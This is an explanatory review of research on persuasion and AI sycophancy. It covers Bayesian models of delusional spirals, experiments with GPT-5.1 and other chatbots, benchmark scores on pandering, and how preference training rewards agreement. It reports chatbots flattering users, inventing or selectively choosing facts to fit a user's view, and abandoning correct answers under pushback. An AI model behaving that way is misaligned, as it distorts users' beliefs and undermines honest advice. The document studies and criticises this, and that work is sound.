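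Theories differ on whether it is better to speak first or last. In Schwartzstein and Sunderam's theory, the last persuader has the advantage because they can design a story to beat the ones people have already heard. *Causal Persuasion* (2026), which models disputes about what causes what, finds that the first persuader has the advantage because they can make the audience resistant to later stories.

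### Advisors and investors

Barron and Fries (2024), in *Narrative Persuasion*, tested these ideas by pairing advisors with investors online. Each pair saw ten years of successes and failures at an imaginary company. Both knew that the company had changed its chief executive once, but not when. The advisor sent the investor a story that gave a year for the change and the chance of success before and after it. The investor then estimated the current executive's yearly chance of success, and a more accurate estimate gave him a better chance of winning a £3.75 bonus. A third of advisors did best if the estimate was accurate, a third if it was high and a third if it was low. Investors knew this, but not which kind of advisor they had.

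In one version of the experiment, advisors knew the true figures. In another, they knew no more than the investors, and the investors knew this, so they had no reason to defer to the advisors. In both versions, investors gave higher estimates when their advisors wanted high ones than when their advisors wanted low ones.

About 30% of informed advisors who wanted a high or low estimate told the truth anyway. Investors who received a false story from such an advisor ended up about nine percentage points further from the truth than those who received a true one. The lies probably did less harm than this, since the true stories must have helped some investors.

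In a third version, investors chose between a human advisor's story and one from a computer program. When the program's story was entirely true, they still chose the human's 49% of the time, about as often as if they had chosen at random. Not all of these choices were mistakes, since a third of the human advisors were trying to help. In later rounds, the program always gave the true figure for the current executive, but its account of the earlier years either fitted the results very well or was random. Investors were 7.8 percentage points less likely to choose the human's story when the program's fitted well. This is good evidence that fit itself persuades people, because the figure that mattered to investors was the same in both cases.

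Advisors seem to have understood this. Those who wanted a high estimate exaggerated the current executive's chance of success and understated the previous one's, which made their stories fit better. They also wrote better-fitting stories when they had to compete with another story.

Barron and Fries showed some investors only the advisor's claim about the current executive and showed others the whole story, including the explanation. On average, the explanation made no difference to how close investors came to the advisor's claim. The worst explanations left them about three points further from the claim than no explanation did, while the best brought them less than one point closer.

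Barron and Fries also tried three ways of protecting investors. They told some what their advisor stood to gain, asked others to interpret the results before hearing the advisor's story, and hid the results from a third group's advisors so they couldn't fit a story to them. None of these brought investors closer to the truth on average. Telling investors about the advisor's incentives reduced the difference between the effects of false and true stories by about four points. But these investors also seemed to distrust biased advisors who were telling the truth, which would explain why the disclosure didn't help overall.

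The experiments support the assumption that people can change their beliefs without new facts and tend to prefer stories that fit the facts they have, but people don't always choose the story that fits best. Improving a story's fit by a tenth of the full scale made investors only about three percentage points more likely to choose it. Investors also reacted to the advisor's incentives, so people don't always ignore a persuader's motives. In *Causal Narratives*, Charles and Kendall (2025) found that people vary widely in how they respond to the causal stories they receive, because they also construct their own.

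These experiments can't show whether competition brings people back to their priors, because each story had to state an exact chance of success. If the new executive has succeeded in both of two years, the best-fitting figure is 100%, while someone who began with no idea should say 75%, so a better fit makes beliefs more extreme. Tony Fan and Fries found this effect in a later experiment, *Narratives, belief movements, and economic fluctuations*, in which people who received a well-fitting story overreacted to recent results and changed their minds more sharply over time.

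## Can agreement mislead someone who reasons correctly?

An investor who adopts the best-fitting story violates Bayes' rule, because she drops her other interpretations instead of weighing them. A listener who weighs all her interpretations can still be misled, as the agreeable colleague's listeners were when they assumed he was as discerning as a doctor.

A single remark from a colleague has a limited effect, but a chatbot can talk with someone for hours. Chatbots are also prone to *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with users, flatter them or validate what they say without good reason. Two papers from February 2026 examine how prolonged agreement of this kind would affect someone who reasons perfectly.

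### Examples that come from the user's own guess

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, treat sycophancy as a biased choice of examples. A user tells a chatbot what she suspects, and it replies with an example. An unbiased chatbot takes its example from the world regardless of what she said, while a sycophantic one produces the kind of example she would expect if she were right. She doesn't know this, so she counts the example as independent evidence.

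Suppose a bag holds either 80% red marbles or 80% blue ones, and each of 100 users thinks it is 70% likely to be mostly red. When they guess, 70 say "mostly red" and 30 say "mostly blue". The chatbot then claims to draw a marble, but it never looks in the bag. Instead, it invents the result of a random draw from the kind of bag the user named.

Of the 70 who said "mostly red", 56 hear that the marble was red and 14 that it was blue. Of the other 30, 6 hear "red" and 24 hear "blue". So 62 people hear "red", and by Bayes' rule each one's confidence that the bag is mostly red rises from 70% to 56/62, or about 90%. The 38 who hear "blue" drop to 14/38, or about 37%. The average over all 100 is still exactly 70%. Real draws would have moved the average to about 80% if the bag was mostly red and to about 48% if it was mostly blue.

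The general proof is short. Let p(h) be the users' belief in a hypothesis h before the example, and p(d) the probability they give to hearing example d. Then

average new belief in h = Σ [p(d | h) × p(h) / p(d)] × p(d) = Σ p(d | h) × p(h) = p(h),

where the sum runs over all possible examples. The first p(d) comes from Bayes' rule, and the second is how often the chatbot actually produces d. They are equal because the chatbot draws on each hypothesis as often as users state it, and users state each one in proportion to how strongly they believe it. They therefore cancel, and the true contents of the bag appear nowhere in the result.

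Individual users' beliefs do change. If each user keeps to her first guess and hears ten draws, about eight will be the colour she expects. Each draw multiplies or divides the odds by four, so eight draws for her guess and two against it multiply the odds in its favour by 4,096. The 70 users end up almost certain that the bag is mostly red, and the 30 almost certain that it is mostly blue. The average belief that it is mostly red is still about 70%, although no individual user is still at 70%.

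The result about the average depends on people stating each hypothesis in proportion to their belief. If all 100 users named the bag they thought likelier, the chatbot would give all of them draws from a mostly red bag. The average would then rise to about 80% even if the real bag was mostly blue, so a whole population could move away from the truth. Each user would grow more certain even without this assumption, whether or not she enjoys agreement or looks for it.

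### The number game

Batista and Griffiths tested their account with a version of a well-known puzzle. In 1960, the psychologist Peter Wason showed people the numbers 2-4-6 and asked them to discover the rule by proposing other triples. People who suspected "even numbers going up by two" tended to propose triples like 8-10-12, and learned that these fitted. But the rule was only that the numbers had to increase, so such tests could never show that their guess was wrong.

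In what psychologists call the *positive test strategy*, people check a hypothesis by looking at cases where it predicts a "yes". This is often sensible. Someone who thinks her keys are in the desk should look there, not search every other room to rule it out. The strategy fails when the hypothesis is narrower than the real rule, because then every case that fits the hypothesis also fits the rule.

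In the new version, 557 people recruited online played with a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The rule was that all three numbers had to be even. Players saw 2-4-6 and then two more triples from the chatbot, rather than proposing their own. After each triple, they guessed the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be correct. The researchers told the chatbot to behave differently in each of five groups, four of which are in the table.

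| Chatbot's triples | Players who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Chosen to contradict the player's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Chosen to fit the player's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Default chatbot, with no instructions about which triples to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

In the fifth group, the chatbot had instructions to praise players enthusiastically but no instructions about triples, and 11.8% of the players found the rule. Praise alone therefore did no visible harm in this game, where success depended on the choice of examples.

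A careful reasoner could easily become more confident in a wrong guess here. There are 125,000 ways to write three even numbers up to 100, but only 48 of them go up by two each time. If the chatbot picked at random from the triples that fit the rule, seeing 8-10-12 should multiply the odds of "up by two" against the real rule, "three even numbers", by about 2,600. But if the chatbot chose 8-10-12 because the player had just guessed "up by two", the triple is no evidence for that guess.

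People who saw random triples mostly learned that they were wrong. About 70% of them still failed to find the rule, but their confidence fell sharply, as it should have. With the default chatbot, 94% failed, and players ended up slightly more confident than when they started.

The experiment supports the claim about confidence better than the claim about discovery. Batista and Griffiths predicted that triples chosen to fit a guess would lead to fewer discoveries than triples chosen to contradict it. The rates were 8.4% and 14.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.143). The much larger gap between the default chatbot and random triples is convincing, but Batista and Griffiths had not listed that comparison among their predictions.

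More players also dropped out of the random group, where 16.1% gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those whose triples fitted their guesses. The fall of 56.8 points therefore describes only those who stayed. Dropout probably doesn't explain the difference in discovery. Even if the discovery figure also left out a sixth of the random group, and all of them had failed, the group's rate would still have been about 25%.

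The task was also artificial. It took a typical player under six minutes, paid $1.10, and concerned a rule that nobody had cared about before. People's beliefs about politics or their own health are harder to shift, though Batista and Griffiths suggest that chatbots may also be less likely to contradict people on these subjects. It is also unclear why the default chatbot behaved as it did. Its training may have favored agreement because people reward it, or it may have treated a player's guess as a request for more examples that fit the guess.

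### A hundred rounds of conversation

PPC Land's *Always sycophantic chatbots deluded 50 of simulated users MIT model finds* describes the second paper, "Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians", by Kartik Chandra and three colleagues. In their model, a *delusional spiral* is a conversation in which a user grows more confident of something false. They call the spiral catastrophic if her confidence ever passes 99%, a threshold that represents being sure enough to act, for example by cancelling a vaccination.

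The simulated user wonders whether vaccines are safe. In the simulation they are, but she starts at 50%. Each round has four steps:

1. She states an opinion, choosing it at random in proportion to her current belief. At 70%, she says "safe" seven times in ten.
2. The chatbot privately looks up two facts. Because vaccines are safe, each fact has a 3/5 chance of suggesting safety and a 2/5 chance of suggesting danger. If they were dangerous, these chances would be reversed.
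3. The chatbot reports one fact. An impartial chatbot picks one of the two at random and reports it truthfully. A sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just stated, and will invent it if necessary.
4. She revises her belief by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the chatbot is impartial.

Suppose she happens to say "dangerous" in the first round and the chatbot supplies a fact to match. Such a fact would be 1.5 times as likely if vaccines were dangerous as if they were safe (3/5 divided by 2/5), so her belief that they are dangerous rises from 50% to 60%. That makes her more likely to say "dangerous" again. A second fact suggesting danger takes her to 69% and a third to 77%. Each fact suggesting safety cancels out one suggesting danger, but if she hears twelve more suggesting danger than safety, her original odds are multiplied by about 130 (1.5 to the twelfth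 power), which puts her past 99%.

An impartial chatbot rarely leads her there. Over 100 rounds she should hear about 60 reports of safety and 40 of danger, and that surplus of 20 makes her nearly certain of the truth. She can still have bad luck early on, but the chance that reports of danger are ever twelve ahead is (2/3)¹², or about 0.8%.

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations at each of eleven levels of sycophancy, from none to total. Even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, more simulated users fell into catastrophic spirals than with an impartial chatbot. When every reply was sycophantic, about half of the users became 99% sure that vaccines are dangerous. The chatbot's replies then contained no information about vaccines, so the opinions a user happened to state early on determined what she came to believe.

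The researchers also tried a chatbot that invented facts just as often but at random. It misled fewer people, because its inventions didn't follow what the user had just said. So matching replies to users' opinions does harm beyond that of the false statements themselves. The exact percentages mean less, since the researchers chose figures like 3/5 and 2/5 for plausibility rather than estimating them from real conversations.

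### A chatbot that says only true things

A chatbot that can't invent facts can still choose which of its two facts to report. Similarly, the salesman in Read the Sequences' *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* must tell the truth about a box that might contain a diamond, but he can leave out some of what he knows.

Chandra and colleagues found that this restriction greatly reduced catastrophic spirals but did not bring them down to the level seen with an impartial chatbot, even when only a tenth of replies were sycophantic. One can work out why from the figures in their model. If the user says "dangerous", a chatbot that always selects its facts to please her can find a true fact that agrees with her unless both facts suggest safety, which happens 36% of the time. It therefore agrees with her 64% of the time, compared with 40% for an impartial chatbot. If she says "safe", she hears a fact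 suggesting danger only when both facts do, which happens 16% of the time.

When her belief in danger is at 50%, she states each opinion equally often, so these figures average out to 40%, the same as with an impartial chatbot, and she tends to drift towards the truth. But the more she believes in danger, the more often she says so and the more support she gets. Once her belief is above about 71%, more than half of the facts she hears support it, and she tends to drift further from the truth. Hearing three more reports of danger than of safety at the start is enough to take her past this level. Given enough rounds, she has about a 15% chance of becoming 99% sure of danger at some point, although everything she has heard is true.

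In a later mathematical model, *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026), a user's opinion may also switch between two states, one of them delusional.

### A user who has been warned

The simulated user so far has never suspected the chatbot of sycophancy. Chandra and colleagues therefore simulated another user who knew the chatbot might be sycophantic, but not how often. She first treated every level of sycophancy, from none to total, as equally likely, then revised this estimate along with her belief about vaccines.

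Suspicion helps. Suppose she knows that half the replies are sycophantic and always agree with her. When she says "dangerous", she should expect agreement 80% of the time if vaccines are dangerous and 70% if they are safe. An agreeing reply now multiplies the odds by only 8/7, or about 1.14, and she would need a net 35 of them to pass 99%. A reply that contradicts her must be impartial, so it still counts in full, and she gives it more weight than one that agrees.

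The warning made catastrophic spirals much rarer. According to PPC Land, the chart of these spirals has a scale that goes up to 60% for unsuspecting users but only 1.5% for warned ones. Warned users still spiralled more often than with an impartial chatbot when between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic. The rate declined when more than about 60% of replies were sycophantic, because constant agreement makes sycophancy easier to detect.

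Oddly, combining the two remedies worked less well than warning users alone. Warned users spiralled more often when the chatbot could say only true things than when it could invent facts, and more often than with an impartial chatbot once at least a fifth of replies were sycophantic. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selective truth is harder to detect, which fits the figures above. A chatbot that invents facts to please can agree with the user every time, while one limited to the truth sometimes has to contradict her and so looks more like an impartial one.

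In *The Sycophancy Externality*, Konigsberg (2026) reran the model and got similar results. At a high level of sycophancy, about 45% of unsuspecting users became deluded, but almost none of the warned users did. Konigsberg then had each user talk to a trusting friend. After ten rounds with someone who had used a fully sycophantic chatbot, an unsuspecting friend's beliefs differed by about 10% from what they would otherwise have been. Warned users affected their friends 85–95% as much as unsuspecting users did.

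Konigsberg concludes that warned users protect themselves but not other people, because they pass on a moderate-sounding bias that friends don't notice. The measure doesn't quite establish this. It compares the friend's belief with what she would have believed if the user had learned the truth from an impartial chatbot. A warned user who learned nothing would also score badly, because they would have nothing useful to tell the friend, so some of what Konigsberg calls contagion may be missing information rather than bias.

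### The prosecutor and the judge

Chandra and colleagues compare their warned user to a judge in an example from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011). The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts anyone who is at least 50% likely to be guilty. The prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible. He can choose how to investigate, for instance which tests to order and which witnesses to call, but the law requires him to report the full outcome honestly. The judge knows the prosecutor's goal, the choices open to him and what the law requires of him.

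Of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty. The judge acquits everyone if there is no investigation and convicts 30 if the investigation is perfect. The prosecutor gets more convictions from an investigation that points to guilt for all 30 guilty defendants and also for 30 of the 70 innocent ones. When the evidence points to guilt, the judge knows that the chance of guilt is 30 out of 60, which is just enough for her to convict. She therefore convicts 60 people, although she knows that only 30 of them are guilty.

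Bayes' rule requires the judge's belief, averaged over everything she might hear, to equal her prior. Here she thinks the chance of guilt is 50% in 60 cases and 0% in the other 40, which averages 30%. The prosecutor therefore can't make her overestimate how many defendants are guilty overall. He can only arrange her beliefs so that she is sure enough to convict in as many cases as possible.

The judge is no worse off for listening to the prosecutor. If she acquitted everyone, she would be right about the 70 innocent defendants. With the prosecutor's investigation, she is right about 30 guilty defendants and 40 innocent ones, also 70 in total. She is also perfectly calibrated, since she thinks each person she convicts has a 50% chance of being guilty, and half of them are. The prosecutor has changed her decisions, but the evidence supports everything she believes.

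The same restriction makes it hard for people to fool themselves on purpose, because someone who knows how her evidence was selected can't expect it to favour the conclusion she hopes for. In *The Externalist's Guide to Fishing for Compliments*, Salow imagines someone who wants to believe that his colleagues like him, so he talks mainly to those most likely to praise him. If he bears in mind how he chose them, he will already expect praise, and lukewarm praise will be evidence against what he wants to believe. Salow compares him to a juror who has heard only the prosecution. She knew that it would present incriminating facts, so she should become more suspicious only if they are worse than she expected.

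### How often can a well-informed reasoner go badly wrong?

This restriction also sets a limit on delusional spirals. Suppose a user starts at even odds and her assumptions about the chatbot are right, meaning that the probabilities she gives to the different kinds of chatbot match how common they are. She doesn't have to know exactly which kind she has.

Suppose there are 19,800 conversations like hers, with vaccines safe in half and dangerous in half, and each stops the first time she becomes 99% sure that vaccines are dangerous. Because her assumptions are right, she is well calibrated, so vaccines must be dangerous in at least 99 of every 100 conversations that stop. Even if all 9,900 conversations in which vaccines are dangerous stop, at most 100 of the 9,900 in which they are safe can stop too. So if vaccines are safe, the chance that she ever becomes 99% sure they are dangerous is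 at most 100 in 9,900, or 1 in 99.

In general, for any level of confidence c,

chance of ever reaching confidence c in a falsehood ≤ (prior odds of the falsehood) × (1 − c) / c.

A longer conversation or a cleverer choice of replies doesn't raise this limit, as long as she has allowed for such chatbots. The limit does depend on how sure she was of the falsehood at the start. If she begins 80% sure, her prior odds are 4 to 1 and the limit rises to about 4%.

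This is a case of a theorem that Jean Ville proved in 1939. *Test Martingales, Bayes Factors and p-Values* (Shafer, Shen and colleagues, 2009) explains it through gambling. If a gambler starts with $1, makes only fair bets and never risks more than she has, her chance of ever reaching $99 is at most 1 in 99. The $1 corresponds to the user's even odds on the falsehood. If vaccines are safe, then by the user's own assumptions each reply is a fair bet on whether they are dangerous.

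The limit is an average over the kinds of chatbot she thinks she might meet, and the risk with a particular kind can be higher. *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (2026) gives the same caution about a similar limit in statistics, where the error rate for very small effects may exceed the average. Warned users in the simulation could therefore have rates of up to 1.5% at some levels of sycophancy, even though their average over all levels can't be much above 1%. Someone who rightly trusts an impartial chatbot already has a 0.8% chance of being misled by bad luck.

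How well the limit protects her depends on how likely she initially thought it was that she would get the kind of chatbot she actually has. If she gave that kind a prior probability of w, her risk with it is at most 1/(99w), which is about 2% when w is 50% and about 10% when w is 10%. If she gave such a flatterer only a 1% chance, the formula gives more than 100%, so the limit doesn't protect her at all.

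### What "ideal" means

An ideal Bayesian can be manipulated, because she can reason correctly from false assumptions. The United Nations University's article *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* mistakenly describes her as someone who "by definition, should be immune to manipulation", though that is a natural reading of the term "ideal Bayesian".

The unsuspecting user in the simulation is ideal in this limited sense. She assigns zero probability to the chatbot being sycophantic, and Bayes' rule can never raise a probability of zero. Even if the chatbot agreed with her a hundred times in a row, she would conclude only that the evidence about vaccines was remarkably one-sided.

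Chandra and colleagues argue that if even a perfect reasoner can spiral, ordinary people certainly can. This doesn't quite follow from the results for unsuspecting users, because an ordinary person reasons less accurately but may also be less trusting. She might get bored, ask a friend, or notice that the chatbot agreed just as readily when she said the opposite. People do fall into delusions while talking to chatbots, but we need evidence from real users to establish that.

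The warned user better deserves to be called ideal, because both her arithmetic and her assumptions about the chatbot are right. Agreement rarely deludes her, but it can keep her from learning the truth. After 100 rounds with an impartial chatbot, she would probably be almost certain that vaccines are safe. If the chatbot always invents facts to please her, she realises that its replies are worthless and is still only about 50% sure after 100 rounds.

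## What do agreeable AI systems do to the people who use them?

Chandra and colleagues chose how sycophantic their simulated chatbots would be. Developers rarely intend real chatbots to be sycophantic, but they train them partly on what people think of their answers, and people tend to like answers that agree with them.

### How training can reward agreement

A language model first learns to predict text. To turn it into an assistant, developers commonly show people two answers to the same question and ask which is better. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict these choices and gives every answer a score. Developers then adjust the assistant so that its answers score higher. In this part of the training, the only check on whether an answer is true is whatever checking the people comparing the answers do.

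Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 people who believe antibiotics cure colds compare an answer that politely contradicts them with one that agrees. Twenty look the matter up and choose the correct answer. The other 80 go by their impression, and 60 of them choose the answer that agrees. The false answer wins by 60 to 40. One might expect the assistant to end up giving it 60% of the time, but the result can be much more lopsided. In a standard version of the method, training that fully succeeds multiplies the assistant's original odds of giving the false answer by

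(60/40)^(1/β),

where β is a setting that limits how far the training may change the assistant. If β is 0.1 and the assistant was equally likely to give either answer at first, the odds become 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1. A modest preference among the raters has become a fixed habit.

Mrinank Sharma and colleagues documented such habits in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). According to a summary in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), assistants dropped correct answers when users challenged them and gave work more favourable feedback when users said it was their own. The records of people's choices that developers use for training could also favour answers that agreed with the user over more truthful ones. The problem is hard to train away because users are often right, and the assistant should then agree with them.

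In the best-known failure, in April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered people so much. The company later said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened another signal that limited sycophancy. Users in a trial had liked the new version. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update without testing it for sycophancy. Ratings had a similar effect on the paid senders in Thaler's experiment.

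### How often chatbots agree

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that 11 AI models, given thousands of accounts of personal situations, endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did.

This figure is a difference in percentage points, which makes the gap sound smaller than it is. An earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), lists the counts for about 3,000 requests for advice. Among answers that took a clear side, 39% of those from humans endorsed the user's action, compared with 77% to 94% of those from the models. The models therefore endorsed users about 2 to 2.4 times as often.

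Most answers took no clear side. The models openly approved in about 25% of all their answers and openly disapproved in only about 3%, while people openly approved in about 12% and openly disapproved in 19%. But the human answers came from advice columnists and popular Reddit replies, which may be blunter than what a friend would say.

Cheng and colleagues also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these writers to be in the wrong, but the models took the writer's side in 51% of the posts. One writer had found no bins in a park and left bags of rubbish hanging from a tree. A person replied that visitors to parks without bins are expected to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the writer's intention to clean up "commendable".

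Cheng and colleagues tested these models between March and August 2025. When the final paper appeared in March 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pointed to their recent work on reducing sycophancy, according to *AI Is Giving You Bad Advice to Make You Feel Validated*, an Associated Press report in ScienceAlert. Newer measurements suggest that some developers have made progress, at least in ordinary conversation.

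In *Pander Score*, Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026) tested 18 models on 349 factual claims. For each claim, they generated 32 messages from users who seemed to believe it, doubt it or have no view, and removed messages that contained new evidence. Two other AI models estimated how likely the claim sounded in each message and each answer. The score measures how far the answers follow the users' opinions. It is zero if the user's opinion makes no difference and 100 if the tested model's expressed belief moves as far as the user's in log-odds.

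Suppose a chatbot tells a user with no view that a claim is about 20% likely, which is odds of 1 to 4. Another user seems 90% sure of the claim, which is odds of 9 to 1. When answering her, a chatbot with a score of 28 multiplies its original odds by 9 to the power 0.28, or about 1.85, which makes the claim sound 32% likely. A chatbot with a score of 70 makes it sound 54% likely.

| Model, August 2026 | Score in conversation | Score when given a task |
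|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | 28 | 70 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash (Google) | 16 | 65 |
| Grok 4.6 (xAI) | 14 | 34 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 7 | 18 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta) | 5 | 17 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 1 | 19 |

All 18 models pandered more when the user gave them a task that took the claim for granted. Going along with a premise is often fine, as when someone wants talking points for a debate, so Botas and colleagues counted only tasks where the truth clearly mattered. In one example, a doctor says that a patient's symptoms indicate no serious risk and asks for a report recommending discharge. Similarly, a chatbot that would correct the woman with the cold if she asked whether antibiotics help might still write her a persuasive note asking her doctor for some. A chatbot can correct a false claim without refusing the task. When a user wanted a sign containing an exaggerated health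 statistic, Claude Fable 5 wrote the sign with a corrected figure, while Grok 4.6 repeated the exaggeration.

The ranking is more reliable than the scores. One of the two AI judges gave every model a task score 6 to 34 points higher than the other judge did. The test also covers only a single message and reply, and a chatbot that never changed its position, even when a user gave it good evidence, would do very well on it.

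### Arguments with friends and family

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments, with 2,405 people in total, to test how agreement affects the person receiving it. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in someone else's conflict, such as one in which a man announces his wife's pregnancy at a family Christmas three weeks after his sister-in-law's miscarriage. They read a reply that said they were either in the right or in the wrong. In the third experiment, 800 people described a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to regard the user's behaviour as either reasonable or unreasonable.

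People whose chatbot took their side rated themselves as more in the right. On a seven-point scale, the difference was about two points in the first experiment, one and a half in the second and one in the third. These people were also less willing to apologise, put things right or change their behaviour, by 1.45, 1.03 and 0.49 points respectively. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read agreement.

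People still preferred the chatbot that agreed with them. They rated its answers 9–15% higher in quality, trusted it 6–9% more in the first and third experiments, and said they were more likely to use it again. In the third experiment, about 7% of participants in the agreeable group and 8% in the critical group described their chatbot as objective or fair without being asked, so people didn't seem to notice that either chatbot had taken sides in advance.

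In the third experiment, the researchers assigned the chatbot's verdict at random, so it carried no information and should not have changed anyone's opinion. The experiment shows that such a verdict can still influence people. It doesn't show that agreement made them wrong, because the real conflicts were deliberately ambiguous and nobody established who was to blame.

The experiments tested two possible remedies. In the first experiment, some participants read a warm, chatty reply and others read a neutral, machine-like one with the same content. Tone made no detectable difference to how right they felt. The estimated change in the effect of agreement was −0.07 points, give or take a little under half a point, so tone could have mattered slightly, but not nearly as much as content. In the second experiment, everyone read replies written by AI, but half believed that a person had written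 theirs. That half trusted the writer more and rated the reply higher. Yet agreement influenced both groups to a similar degree, so telling people they are talking to a machine apparently doesn't protect them.

The lack of a neutral chatbot weakens all three experiments. The critical chatbot was as biased as the agreeable one, in the opposite direction. Participants rated themselves only afterwards, so the gap could be because agreement made people surer of themselves, because criticism made them less sure, or both. Cheng and colleagues considered neutral replies but found that people often took them as approval.

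### Political opinions

Measuring opinions before and after a conversation helps with this problem. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments that did this with 3,285 people. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the design. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. Some discussed gun control with a version that validated their views, some with a version that questioned those views, and some with the ordinary version. A control group talked about owning cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and added abortion, immigration and universal healthcare as topics.

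Talking to the validating chatbot made people's opinions more extreme and more certain, while talking to the questioning one made them less so. The validating chatbot also led people to rate themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. People considered the validating chatbot unbiased and the questioning one highly biased, as Gentzkow and Shapiro's model predicts for people who judge a source by what they already believe.

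In the third experiment, some chatbots gave participants facts, while others only validated or disagreed with them. Rathje and colleagues found that one-sided facts made opinions more extreme and certain, whereas validation made the conversation enjoyable. The facts had much the same effect as the one-sided arguments about the school with the failing water supply. This result suggests that a chatbot could be pleasant to talk to without distorting people's opinions if it validated the person but gave facts from both sides.

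### An accurate assistant that people liked less

Naveed and Fain got a less alarming result for opinions. They compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: a default with no special instructions, one instructed to put accuracy ahead of agreement, one instructed to be mildly sycophantic, and one instructed to be strongly sycophantic. All four answered 53–54% of ordinary knowledge questions correctly.

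The assistants differed when a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer. After several rounds of this, the accuracy-first version still answered 81.9% of questions correctly in a test of common misconceptions, compared with 59.6% for the default, 44.7% for the mildly sycophantic version and 8.7% for the strongly sycophantic one. The assistants had not lost any knowledge, since they had done equally well without the pressure.

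In a separate study, 200 people each talked with one of these assistants about three proposals: stronger moderation of social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. On five-point scales, people rated the accuracy-first assistant 3.66 for respect and the strongly sycophantic one 4.47. They were also less satisfied with the accuracy-first assistant than with the default (3.76 against 4.41) and trusted it less (3.73 against 4.26). The two sycophantic versions did no better than the default, perhaps because the default already agreed with users so often.

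These people were discussing matters of opinion, and the accuracy figures come from a different task that they never saw, so they had not chosen falsehood over truth. The study also can't separate the effect of disagreeing from the effect of how the assistant disagreed, so the accurate assistant might have earned better ratings if it had been more tactful. In another study, 198 people used the assistants for feedback on emails, and the finished emails were about equally good whichever assistant had helped.

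In Naveed and Fain's study, participants changed their opinion rating in about 37% of discussions, with no detectable difference between the four assistants. This doesn't necessarily contradict Rathje and colleagues' finding that sycophancy made opinions more extreme, because a person who moves from 5 to 6 and one who moves from 5 to 4 have both changed their opinion, but only the first has become more extreme. Participants moved away from the neutral point in 19% of discussions with the accuracy-first assistant and 26–28% with the others. That difference is in the direction we would expect from Rathje and colleagues' results, but Naveed and Fain don't report a test of it. Confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the accuracy-first assistant and 3.6% with the default. After a correction for the number of outcomes tested, the overall difference in how often confidence fell narrowly missed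 the usual standard for significance (p = 0.056).

Naveed and Fain also had a smaller sample, with about 50 people per assistant compared with about 270 per group in Rathje's first experiment. As a rough guide, a comparison between two groups of 50 has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.56 standard deviations, while two groups of 270 have the same chance of detecting a difference of 0.24. Having three discussions per person improves Naveed and Fain's chances somewhat, but they could still easily have missed a modest effect.

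The topics may also explain part of the difference. American political parties have fought over guns and abortion for decades, and people who already belong to a side may welcome more arguments for it. Fewer people identify with a side on the four-day week. The instructions differed too, since Rathje's questioning chatbot was told to challenge people, while the accuracy-first assistant was told to disagree only when it had a reason. Finally, if one-sided facts are what make opinions extreme, a sycophantic assistant that mostly offers praise should have little effect. No one has yet varied these features within a single experiment, but the two papers conflict less than their main findings suggest.

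### Three weeks with a neutral comparison

Studying a single conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot may reveal little about people who use one for months. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Most had 12 conversations about personal matters with an agreeable, neutral or challenging chatbot, and the rest used no chatbot. The model leaned towards agreement, so the researchers added a second step to remove validating language from the neutral chatbot's replies. The topics included ending a friendship and neglecting sleep, where uncritical support could do some harm.

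The agreeable chatbot had no detectable effect on people's intellectual humility compared with the neutral one. Unlike Rathje's validating chatbots, it also didn't lead people to rate themselves more favourably against the average person. People felt surer of their views after talking to the agreeable chatbot than to the challenging one, but no surer than after talking to the neutral one. In another experiment with 1,099 people, a single agreeable conversation about a conflict did not make them blame the other person more than a neutral conversation did.

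These results suggest that some of the gap in Cheng's experiments, though not necessarily all of it, came from the critical chatbot making people doubt themselves. Cheng's agreeable chatbot had instructions to treat the user as morally in the right, and people who have just heard that they are in the right may respond differently from people who have heard general support. Myra Cheng and Cinoo Lee also co-wrote the three-week study, so the two sets of findings don't come from rival groups.

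By the end, people who used the agreeable chatbot were less satisfied with their real-world social contact than the neutral group (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70), although they spent about as much time with other people. They felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives, and were nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask friends and family. These differences are small, and the one in satisfaction was an exploratory result, but they matter to someone who holds a false belief. The woman with the cold, for example, is most likely to discover her mistake by talking to someone who might contradict her.

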